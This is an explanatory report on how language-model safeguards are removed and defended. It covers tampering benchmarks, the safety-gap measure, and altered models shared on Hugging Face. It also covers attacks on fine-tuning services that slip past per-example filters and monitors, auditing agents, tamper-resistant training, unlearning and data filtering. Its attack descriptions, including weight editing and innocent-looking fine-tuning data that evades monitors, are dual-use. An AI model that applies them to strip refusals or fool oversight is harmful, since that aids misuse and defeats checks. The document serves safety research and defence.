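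Post-training had opposite effects in two of the families. After tampering, post-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful than their base versions. The 4-billion-parameter model, for example, averaged 0.76 under malicious tampering, compared with 0.84 for its base version. Post-trained Llama 3 models were more harmful than their base versions, although the difference was very small except at the smallest model size. Hossain and colleagues found that tampered base and post-trained Llama models refused about equally often, but the post-trained ones wrote better answers to harmful requests, so tampering can evidently remove a model's refusals without removing the usefulness it gained from post-training.

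### Why the limit on lost ability matters

Without the 10 per cent limit, the search would have favoured some badly degraded models. When the researchers fine-tuned all of Qwen3-8B's weights to maximise harmfulness alone, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59 to 18 per cent. Such a model may agree to help with anything, but its help probably isn't very useful. The single-letter answers in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests posed a similar problem.

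The 10 per cent limit is somewhat arbitrary. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a 20 per cent loss, harmfulness scores rose further, with especially large jumps for two of the smaller Qwen models. How much ability an attacker would give up presumably depends on their purpose. Someone who wants abusive messages can use a much less capable model than someone who wants working malicious code.

MMLU-Pro also serves as a proxy for every other kind of ability, and it is a reasonably good one. When tampering cut a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10 per cent, its scores for maths, coding, conversation and following instructions fell by at least as much in 79 to 89 per cent of cases.

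### Larger models and added defences

Most of the 21 models are small by the standards of 2026. Hossain and colleagues ran a less thorough test on two larger ones, with 30 combinations of settings for each kind of tampering they tried. After training on harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its 8-billion-weight relative, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83. Of the two larger models, they tried the jailbreak-based training only on Qwen3-32B, and the two Qwen sizes scored almost the same (0.88 and 0.89). These results show no sign that size protects refusals, though two models can't establish a trend.

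The five defended Llama models did little better than the ordinary one. A defence called CRL helped against accidental weakening of safeguards, lowering the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but models with and without it both averaged 0.85 under malicious tampering. TAR, which simulates tampering during training so that the model learns to withstand it, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But even before any tampering, the TAR model answered only about 18 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45 per cent for the ordinary model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

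Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models with 8 billion weights each, using the settings from the original papers. None of the resulting 21 models withstood all the tampering while keeping its abilities. Four of the defences changed the average score under malicious tampering by no more than 0.04 on the two models for which this comparison is reported. Two others severely damaged the Llama models, cutting their MMLU-Pro accuracy from 38–46 per cent to 7–9 per cent, and malicious tampering still produced average scores of at least 0.70. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

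The designers of these defences often assumed a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues tuned two of the defences against a milder attack that used a short training run and little harmful data. One of them, Booster, then cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama base model. Against the full-strength attack, every tuned version still had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. Such defences might be useful where a provider limits what customers can do to a model, but someone who holds the weights can train for longer.

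These results cover only defences that try to preserve refusals, and not those that keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

### The safety gap

A model that complies with harmful requests is dangerous only if it also has dangerous knowledge. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation in California, measured compliance and dangerous knowledge separately and combined them into an estimate of the safety gap. They write that a tester would ideally put realistic weapons questions to a model and compare its answers with those of experts. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous.

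They used two substitutes. They measured knowledge by a model's accuracy on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from the WMDP test. The questions are mostly harmless, but cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need. The researchers counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal didn't count as ignorance. They measured willingness by giving the model 1,111 open-ended requests for help with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and having an automatic judge decide whether it complied.

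If $A$ is the model's accuracy and $C$ is the share of dangerous requests it complies with, its effective dangerous capability is

$$E = A \times C,$$

and the safety gap is $E$ without safeguards minus $E$ with them.

Suppose that a developer releases M in two sizes, and someone then removes the refusals from both:

| | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before → after | Effective dangerous capability, before → after | Safety gap |
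|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small M | 0.50 | 0.04 → 0.90 | 0.020 → 0.450 | 0.430 |
| Large M | 0.80 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.016 → 0.720 | 0.704 |

A developer who tested only the original versions would think large M is slightly safer than small M, but large M is much more dangerous after the change.

Real models showed a similar pattern. Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 per cent for the smallest model to about 85 per cent for the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it typically raised compliance from below 5 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. Effective dangerous capability stayed below 0.05 for nearly all the original models but grew with size in the altered ones. At 95 per cent compliance, those accuracies would give about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest.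 The gap between original and altered models also widened with size in the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights.

Together with TamperBench, this suggests that the gap widens mainly because larger models contain more knowledge, not because their refusals are easier to remove.

The estimate's most basic weakness is that it multiplies scores from two different sets of questions. If a model knows less about the dangerous requests than about the harmless multiple-choice questions, $E$ is too high, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. Picking the right option from four is also easier than explaining a procedure from scratch.

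Guessing also distorts the measure, because a model that knows nothing about biology would still get about 25 per cent of the answers right. Rescaling the invented accuracies so that pure guessing counts as zero turns 0.50 into 0.33 and 0.80 into 0.73. The gaps become about 0.29 for small M and 0.65 for large M, so large M's gap is more than twice small M's, up from about 1.6 times. The published measure may therefore understate how quickly the gap grows.

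Accuracy also doesn't reflect all the damage from tampering. When Dombrowski and colleagues asked Llama models harmless trivia questions, a judge typically rated the fine-tuned versions' answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', although the loss shrank as the models got larger. Editing the weights directly hardly affected quality. A small fine-tuned model may therefore be less useful to an attacker than its safety gap implies, but there is less reason to discount the gap for a large model or one with directly edited weights.

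Finally, a gap can be narrow because the safeguards were weak to begin with. Before anyone altered it, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct complied with many more dangerous requests than related models did, which narrows its gap without making it safer. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, may be a more serious example. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Judging what an attacker could do with a model requires knowing how capable it is without safeguards, as well as the size of the gap.

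### Altered models on Hugging Face

Few people need to remove safeguards themselves, because others have already shared models without them. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) puts the number of models altered by direct editing at over 6,000 in May, a roughly tenfold increase from about 600 in 2024. The two figures cover different sets of tags, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth from May to July.

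However, a tag is only the uploader's description. The counts don't show how many of the models work well, and several entries may contain the same altered model in different file formats. One uploader claims, based on their own tests, that an altered version of GLM-5.3 refuses 7.5 per cent of harmful requests.

Free software can now remove a model's safeguards automatically in a few minutes, NPR reports. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that this used to take a senior employee of a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. A laptop at that price can run only fairly small models, which have the smallest amount of dangerous knowledge to expose. But one person with better hardware can remove the safeguards from a large model and upload it for everyone else to use.

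Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for any of those things. In early October 2026 the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. It left up other models by the same uploader, including another altered GLM-5.3 that users can download after accepting some conditions, and several models that other people openly advertise for cyberattacks. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and left the others.

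The company's own rule seems easy to apply to models advertised for attacks, but it is harder to apply to the thousands with no stated purpose. Schwartz says models without guardrails can help catch criminals and are useful in cybersecurity research. A scientist at a counterterrorism research centre told NPR that police might use one to simulate a terrorist plot. The developer of one removal tool compares AI to a search engine and objects to a handful of companies deciding what people may ask. Even Arditi, whose research made direct editing possible, told Stokel-Walker about feeling "a bit torn" about it.

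### What downloads show about harm

A download shows that someone obtained a copy of a model, but not who they were, whether they ran it, what they asked or whether they acted on the answer. Download counts can overstate the number of users, since one person may download the same file several times, or understate it, since people can share copies privately. The models' developers have no usage records that could resolve these uncertainties.

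The remaining evidence is anecdotal. NPR reports that several people on the social network X said they had used altered models to make pornography. Someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how much explosive it would take to destroy a particular building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted an AI model for scam calls received a recommendation for a removal tool. These cases show that people with bad intentions know about altered models, but not that anyone succeeded in doing something they couldn't have done otherwise.

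Tests of knowledge and compliance might also miss some of the harm. Samuel Hunter, the scientist at the counterterrorism centre, is more worried by the way some altered models encourage people. They may respond enthusiastically to questions about bombs, which could push an isolated person further towards violence even if the technical advice is no better than what a library offers.

### Skill, motive and shared copies

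Most people probably have no wish to cause serious harm, and for a while the public record seemed to support this. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), an article on a web-hosting company's blog, reports that on 6 October 2026, more than a month after Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Altered models may still matter, because some of the people who do want to cause serious harm may be able to alter one.

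By the end of the month Lambert was less confident. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in October as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. The disclosures are weak evidence about altered models, because defenders using hosted models may have found the flaws. The absence of a public attribution is also weak evidence of safety, because attackers can run a model in private.

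The point about skill is weaker, because any number of people can use one altered copy. If 1,000 people want to misuse a model and only ten of them know how to remove its refusals, all 1,000 can have an altered model once one of the ten uploads a copy. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, draws a similar distinction in Stokel-Walker's article, saying that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves but that unrestricted distribution on a mass scale goes well beyond that.

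Those 1,000 people would still need the skill to act on the answers. Someone with instructions for making a toxin has to find the ingredients and do the laboratory work, and an altered model can only advise on these steps. Using malicious code takes less skill and work, particularly if a scaffold lets the model write and run it. Sharing an altered model therefore probably adds more risk in cybersecurity than in biology, at least for people with little training.

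An altered model can also be dangerous when only a small proportion of its users are malicious. If 100,000 people use it and one in 10,000 intends serious harm, the risk depends on how much the model adds to what those ten people could already do. Hugging Face could make altered models harder to find by removing more of them. This would mostly hinder people who can't or won't alter a model themselves, and the developer of the safeguard-removal tool is already working to keep the tool available if platforms take such models down. Taking models down also wouldn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

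## Fine-tuning through a provider's service

A company that fine-tunes a hosted model sends training examples to the provider, which trains the model on its own computers and runs the altered version for the company without releasing the weights. The provider can therefore inspect the data, test the altered model and monitor how people use it.

### Ten examples and 20 cents

In 2023 this control made little difference. Qi and colleagues, who showed that ordinary datasets can weaken refusals by accident, also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service on ten openly harmful examples. The training cost less than 20 cents, according to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by members of the same team. The tuned model complied with most harmful requests, including ones for malware and bomb-making instructions, which the examples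 hadn't covered. Small sets of examples that moderation tools didn't flag also worked. The brief concluded that a closed model with a fine-tuning service is much closer in risk to an open-weight model than regulators tended to assume.

That result comes from an old model and an early version of the service. By 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, were screening the training data and also testing each model after fine-tuning.

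### What the provider can check at each step

Suppose the accountancy firm uploads its 5,000 questions and answers to fine-tune M. The provider first runs an automatic filter over the file. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models its customers could tune, lists four kinds of harmful content: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the filter finds any of these above a set severity, the training job fails. Malware doesn't obviously belong to any of the four. The provider can read every word of the file but can't tell why the customer chose those examples or what they will later ask the model.

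Reinforcement fine-tuning services give the provider less to screen. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a process in which the customer supplies questions and a rule for scoring answers, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The provider can examine the questions and the scoring rule, but there are no sample answers to check before training starts.

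The provider has the most control during training. It chooses which models to offer and which methods to allow. It could also add examples of refusals to the firm's data, or limit how much training changes the opening words of the model's answers. Microsoft and Google both train small add-ons instead of all the model's weights.

The training loss doesn't measure refusals, so the provider has to test the finished model to find out whether they have weakened. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a check across 13 categories, including threats, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a pass mark, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers fail. It tells the customer which categories failed, which helps an honest firm repair its data but also gives an attacker some feedback. By contrast, the evaluation in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*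 is optional, and the customer picks the measures, such as fluency. Google may also run safety checks that it doesn't describe there.

These tests can miss a harmful model, which may behave well on the provider's questions and badly on the ones an attacker has in mind. They can also fail a harmless model. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who was training a model to plan data analysis reported that a dataset that had once passed now failed with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had issued an update to stop this from happening again.

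Privacy commitments limit what a provider can learn from its mistakes. Microsoft's evaluation stores no training data, only the verdict on whether a model is deployable. This reassures a firm with confidential client records, but it leaves Microsoft with less to re-examine if someone later discovers a new kind of attack.

Once the tuned model is running, the provider can filter every request and answer, however the training changed the weights. Microsoft blocks prompts and outputs that exceed a severity threshold, although it lets customers configure these filters. The provider still can't see what happens to an answer after it leaves the service, and it may not know who asked for it. If the accountancy firm puts M on its website, the provider sees one customer account used by thousands of people. In November 2026, Google began letting such firms attach an anonymous label for each user to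 their requests, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google can then trace a violation to one person instead of acting against the whole project.

### Harm that no single example contains

A filter that checks training examples one at a time can miss harm that exists only in the set as a whole. Suppose a lender fine-tunes M on 5,000 letters to loan applicants. Each letter is polite and gives a plausible reason for the decision, so the filter rejects none of them. Only someone who compared the letters would notice that the lender had turned down nearly everyone from one part of the city. M could learn the same bias from them.

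A better filter wouldn't help if it still scored each example separately and rejected those that scored above a threshold. If a fair lender could have written every one of these letters, a threshold low enough to catch the unfair lender would reject the fair lender's letters too.

In *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed that deliberate attacks can exploit this limit. Their argument assumes that providers allow some harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to classify it, and that a model can normally answer a question in several acceptable ways. Both assumptions are realistic. For instance, moderators need to classify abusive messages, so banning all harmful text would block useful work.

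They tested the argument by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on data in which each exchange looked innocent. The tuned model correctly answered 98.4 per cent of the test questions about improvised explosives and all of those about copyright violation. The researchers then added two monitors, which checked each exchange for rule violations and for anything suspicious. They counted only correct answers that neither monitor blocked, and the two versions of the attack still scored 82 and 97 per cent on explosives, and 87 and 100 per cent on copyright. Older attacks, whose exchanges looked odd, fell to between 16 and 34 per cent under the same monitoring. The limit therefore applies to output filters that judge each exchange separately, as well as to training data.

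The practical danger is smaller than these scores suggest. The questions were multiple-choice with four options, so each answer conveyed at most two bits of information, far less than a set of instructions. Davies and colleagues also trained on similar questions whose answers they already had, and they doubt that this is the most practical attack. They tested only monitors that look at one exchange at a time. Comparing many exchanges might reveal the pattern, although they found signs that an attacker could make this harder.

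### Auditing the data and the model together

Besides single examples, a provider can examine the whole dataset, the original model and the tuned one, and it can use what it finds in the data to decide what to ask the models. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) automated this investigation in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, in a scaffold that let it read the training data, question both models, run a standard test of 330 harmful requests and adapt that test to what it had found. It ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10.

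The researchers fine-tuned eight models through OpenAI's service, each with a different known attack that evaded the existing defences. They added five models tuned on harmless data and audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how often audits of the attacked models raised an alarm when the threshold was set to allow false alarms in 1 or 5 per cent of audits of the harmless models.

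| What the auditor could do | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Question the two models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Run the standard harm test | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data and question the models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Read the data, question the models and adapt the harm test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the whole dataset | 4.2% | 59.5% |
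| All of these, plus running code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard test did poorly because some of the tuned models misbehaved only under conditions that the attacker knew. An auditor that had read the data could often work out those conditions and test for them. The auditor was least successful with a dataset that gave no hint of its purpose.

The best result, 56.2 per cent, is uncertain because each row uses 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means a single false alarm. At that rate, the ability to run code apparently raised detection from 4.2 to 56.2 per cent, but at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate it made almost no difference. A few unusually high scores for harmless models could explain the jump. The right-hand column is probably a better guide to how much each tool helps.

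Pooling several audits made the results steadier. Egler and colleagues had ten auditors examine each model separately, then gave their findings to another auditor, which could investigate further. Together, the auditors caught 49.4 per cent of the attacks with no false alarms, using only the training data and questions to the models. A single auditor with the same tools caught 5.6 per cent.

Some false alarms were partly justified. The harmless datasets included Alpaca, which can weaken refusals by accident, and a model tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. The researchers had labelled these models harmless because nobody intended an attack. A provider that mainly cares about how a model behaves might still want to know about them, but it should probably offer to repair the accountancy firm's model rather than close the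 firm's account.

Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work when attacks are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 training jobs, ten of them malicious. At the best rates in the table, an audit would catch five or six of the attacks and wrongly flag about 100 honest customers. The provider would need a second check before penalizing a flagged customer.

Attackers could also target the auditor, for example by including training examples meant to confuse it. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their own auditor and failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so an auditor built on a newer model might catch more, although attackers have newer models too.

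### Verifying customers and withdrawing access

An audit that misses nearly half of all attacks is more useful if getting caught makes it harder for the attacker to try again. Suppose each attempt has a 56.2 per cent chance of detection, independently of the others. Someone who made one attempt from each of three accounts would have about an 82 per cent chance of getting at least one attack through. If the provider verifies its customers' identities and bans anyone it catches, an attacker who is caught needs another convincing identity to try again.

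Providers already verify some customers before relaxing safeguards for them. Google Cloud offers a programme, run by Anthropic, that lets verified organisations use certain Claude models for defensive cybersecurity with some restrictions lifted. Google also reserves the cybersecurity versions of Gemini 4 for approved customers. Neither scheme concerns fine-tuning, but a provider could use the same checks to decide who may tune a capable model. There is much less evidence for these controls than for audits, since Google's release notes describe them without reporting any effect on misuse.

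As a last resort, the provider can switch off a tuned model or close the customer's account. This works even when nobody understands how an attack was done. The provider can't take back answers the customer has already received, so these measures are more useful the sooner it notices a problem.

### What customers could tune in late 2026

None of the three leading American developers clearly offered fine-tuning of its strongest model to ordinary customers in late 2026. OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning covered only the GPT-4.1 family, released in April 2025, and its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed a single model, o4-mini, in June 2026. OpenAI closed the service to new customers in May, and in July it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The last customers lose the ability to train on 6 January 2027, and tuned versions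 of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are due to shut down with their base models on 14 January. OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its notice, so the closure isn't evidence that the company found fine-tuning too dangerous.

Google, by contrast, is expanding fine-tuning, at least for its middle-sized models. On 20 November 2026, Google Cloud made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available, with training in the United States and the European Union. Ten days earlier, it had released Gemini 4 Carbon, its frontier model for complex work, but the launch notes for the Gemini 4 models do not list tuning as a feature. In August, reinforcement fine-tuning was available for two older models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. Customers pay one and a half times the base model's price to use a tuned version.

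It is less clear which Claude models customers can fine-tune. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced tuning for what was then Anthropic's most compact model, and called Amazon's service the only fully managed one for tuning Claude. Tessl listed Claude as tunable in 2026, but that doesn't establish that customers could tune the newest versions.

Keeping the strongest models out of these services limits what an attacker can gain. It may also send some honest customers to open-weight models, which they can fine-tune without any provider screening their data or testing the result.

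## Attempts to make safeguards survive further training

When a model runs without a provider's checks, its only remaining safeguards are in its weights. The two main ways developers have tried to make these last are training the model against simulated tampering, so that later attempts to remove its refusals fail, and keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the refusals exposes less dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues, whose review sets out 16 unsolved technical problems with open-weight models, think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most make this too much trouble.

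### Training against simulated tampering

Tamper-resistant training rewards a model for still refusing harmful requests after an attack. In TAR, one of the defences from TamperBench, the algorithm copies the model, briefly fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would be less effective, and repeats the process hundreds of times.

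This is a nested optimisation, because one training process runs inside another. The inner process imitates the attacker. Starting from the model's weights $\theta_0 = \theta$, it takes $K$ steps of size $\eta$ that reduce a harmful loss $L_{\text{harm}}$, which is low when the model gives harmful answers:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_k).$$

The outer process searches for starting weights from which such attacks fail. In a slightly simplified version of the form given by Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, its objective is

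$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\right] + \lambda L_{\text{ret}}(\theta).$$

- $\theta$ is the set of weights that the developer will release.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the collection of simulated attacks, and $a$ is one attack drawn from it.
- $a(\theta)$ is the set of weights after that attack, which is $\theta_K$ in the inner process.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the attacks.
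- $L_{\text{TR}}$, the tamper-resistance loss, is high when the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals.
- $L_{\text{ret}}$, the retain loss, is high when the unattacked model does badly on harmless text, or when its internal activity has moved far from the original model's.
- $\lambda$ sets how much weight ordinary ability gets relative to resistance.

Suppose the developer of M could choose between three versions with these invented losses:

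| Version of M | $L_{\text{TR}}$ | $L_{\text{ret}}$ | Total if $\lambda = 1$ | Total if $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Fairly resistant, slightly less able | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.215 |
| Very resistant, barely usable | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

The middle version scores best on the objective when $\lambda = 1$, but the barely usable one scores best when $\lambda = 0.1$. Real developers face the same trade-off between usability and resistance, and TAR's poor results in TamperBench show that they may give up usability without gaining much resistance.

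The simulated attacks are also much shorter than real ones can be. Every outer step has to run a whole attack, so the method takes a lot of compute. Kuo and colleagues simulated only 4 to 16 attack steps at a time, although an attacker can run thousands.

A defence called SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. It uses the overlap between gradients, which researchers also use to explain accidental damage to refusals. SEAM trains the model until the gradient for harmful answers points away from the gradient for ordinary ones, so that a step towards better harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. If this worked perfectly, an attacker's fine-tuned model would comply with harmful requests but be too damaged to be useful.

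### Attacks that need no training

Both defences are designed to stop attackers who fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues point out that attackers often do not need to, because a model that learned hazardous material in pretraining still contains it and they only have to get past the refusals. They applied TAR and SEAM to models with 1 to 8 billion weights and tried two well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. One of these, editing the weights directly, is already common on Hugging Face. Before the attacks, the defended models usually complied with less than 10 per cent of harmful requests. The stronger attack raised this to between 16 and 96 per cent, depending on the model, the defence and the test.

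TAR resisted direct editing better than SEAM. On one set of requests, the attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time against an undefended 8-billion-weight Llama model, 73 per cent against the SEAM version and 26 per cent against the TAR version. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 edited versions answered it. With a single edited version chosen in advance, the attack succeeded 58 per cent of the time against SEAM but only 6 per cent against TAR, which is about the rate at which the TAR model answered with no attack. TAR may therefore stop someone who tries only once, but a person who has the weights can keep trying.

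Kuo and colleagues then included direct editing among the attacks simulated in training, which lowered attack success rates by 10 to 20 per cent. That is some progress, but only against attacks the designers already knew about. Casper and colleagues suggest that training against a much wider variety of tampering might give protection that generalises. They also think some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove deeply enough after pretraining.

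### Why unlearning often hides knowledge

In unlearning, the developer adjusts the finished model's weights until it does badly on texts about a hazardous subject and about as well as before on ordinary texts. Circuit breaking, a related method, scrambles the model's internal activity whenever the hazardous subject comes up.

These methods train the model to behave as if it lacked the knowledge, which can leave the knowledge in place. Training stops changing the model once its behaviour meets the objective, and blocking access to the knowledge is probably a smaller change than erasing it.

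The speed of relearning helps distinguish hidden knowledge from deleted knowledge. A model that had lost its knowledge of a subject would have to learn it again from the texts, which should take a lot of training. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of training steps. The few methods that last longer tend to seriously damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

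Some researchers have tried teaching models false information about hazardous procedures, so that a model that no longer refuses would give wrong instructions. But models don't reliably apply the false belief when someone asks about the subject in a different way, and changing one belief can affect others.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

If removing knowledge from a model is so hard, it may be easier to prevent the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The researchers trained one model on unfiltered data and removed documents related to hazardous biology from the training data for the others.

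Their filter had two stages. A word search passed any document with fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious ones, which cleared more than 90 per cent of documents with little computation. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then read the rest and decided which to remove. The researchers also trained a model on data from a stricter filter, which skipped the second stage and discarded every document that the word search had flagged. This removed between 8 and 9.5 per cent of the total, including a lot of harmless biology.

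The filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous biology questions presented without answer options. They showed no measurable loss of ability outside biology.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 scientific documents about the missing subject. After two passes through the documents (10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens), the filtered models had learned some of the material but still scored well below the model trained on unfiltered data. They withstood more than ten times as much training as the best defences applied after pretraining.

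After fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, models protected by circuit breaking soon recovered their knowledge of hazardous biology, while the filtered models learned nothing about it from the same text. The recovered knowledge therefore can't have come from Wikipedia and must have been in the circuit-breaking models' weights all along.

Filtering takes little computation compared with training, and its second stage used only about 0.83 per cent as much as training the model did. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, which would cost around $8,600 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Errors can cost much more, because a developer may not discover that a filter has missed something until a long training run is over, and may then have to start again.

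Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who set international research priorities after a meeting in Singapore, describe curating and filtering training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". The evidence for this comes largely from small models and multiple-choice questions. Larger models learn more from each example, and it is unclear whether they need stricter filtering. They might also infer some of the filtered-out material from harmless science. OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss, a much larger model than those in *Deep Ignorance*, appeared ineffective.

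The method also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data, and O'Brien and colleagues found that the resulting models weren't consistently better at resisting tampering than unfiltered ones. They argue that a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to attempt a harmful request, whereas a laboratory technique may appear in only a small share of documents. A developer therefore can't expect filtering M's training data to protect M's refusals.

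### When someone supplies the missing information

A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models did poorly from memory but well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely stopped it from using the abstract, but none of the defences survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

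How much this matters depends on how much a model adds to the information. O'Brien et al. (2025) argued that it often wouldn't add much, because anyone who could give a model a search tool could also search for themselves. O'Brien, the lead author, has since rejected this argument. O'Brien (2026) describes getting tremendous help from a team of AI agents despite already knowing how to code, which suggests that a capable model can be very useful to people who already have the information. O'Brien now thinks the 2025 paper may have been too optimistic, and that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models.

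Ignorance may still help by making a model worse at finding the information in the first place. Human experts search their own field more effectively than outsiders do, and the same could be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a similar attempt with a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model, with substantially more post-training. As this training progressed, the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the open release, the company removed both and kept the ordinary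 coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the removal solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 per cent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the original K3 had solved 33.3 per cent. The extra training would therefore have added 57.2 percentage points, of which the removal took away 9.5, or about a sixth.

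The effect may have been small partly because the removal came after K3's pretraining and couldn't take away what the model had learned there. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming much more than laboratory work with pathogens overlaps with general knowledge. A model that can understand a large program and find its bugs already has much of what it needs to exploit them.

These scores don't show how well the removal would survive retraining, because both come from models as Moonshot finished them. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models for 10,000 steps to try to restore what they had removed. The equivalent test would be to train the released K3.1 Pro on security material and measure how quickly it caught up with the unfiltered version. Even if it never caught up, the removal would only have prevented the last 9.5 points, since an attacker can get the other 81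 without any retraining.

The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model matched a hosted Anthropic model from June on three new simulated computer networks, although neither completed the hardest network. In *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Baptista (2026) quotes Moonshot as not wanting its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot may have achieved this, since stronger models already existed, though only as hosted services with safeguards.

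### How long safeguards last

Designers of defences have often reported much greater durability than outside testers have found. Casper and colleagues write that designers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best result outside testers have confirmed is around several hundred training steps. Part of this disagreement comes from the difference in units, because each step usually uses several examples. If each step uses 16 examples, 500 steps cover 8,000 examples, so the two figures can describe the same amount of training.

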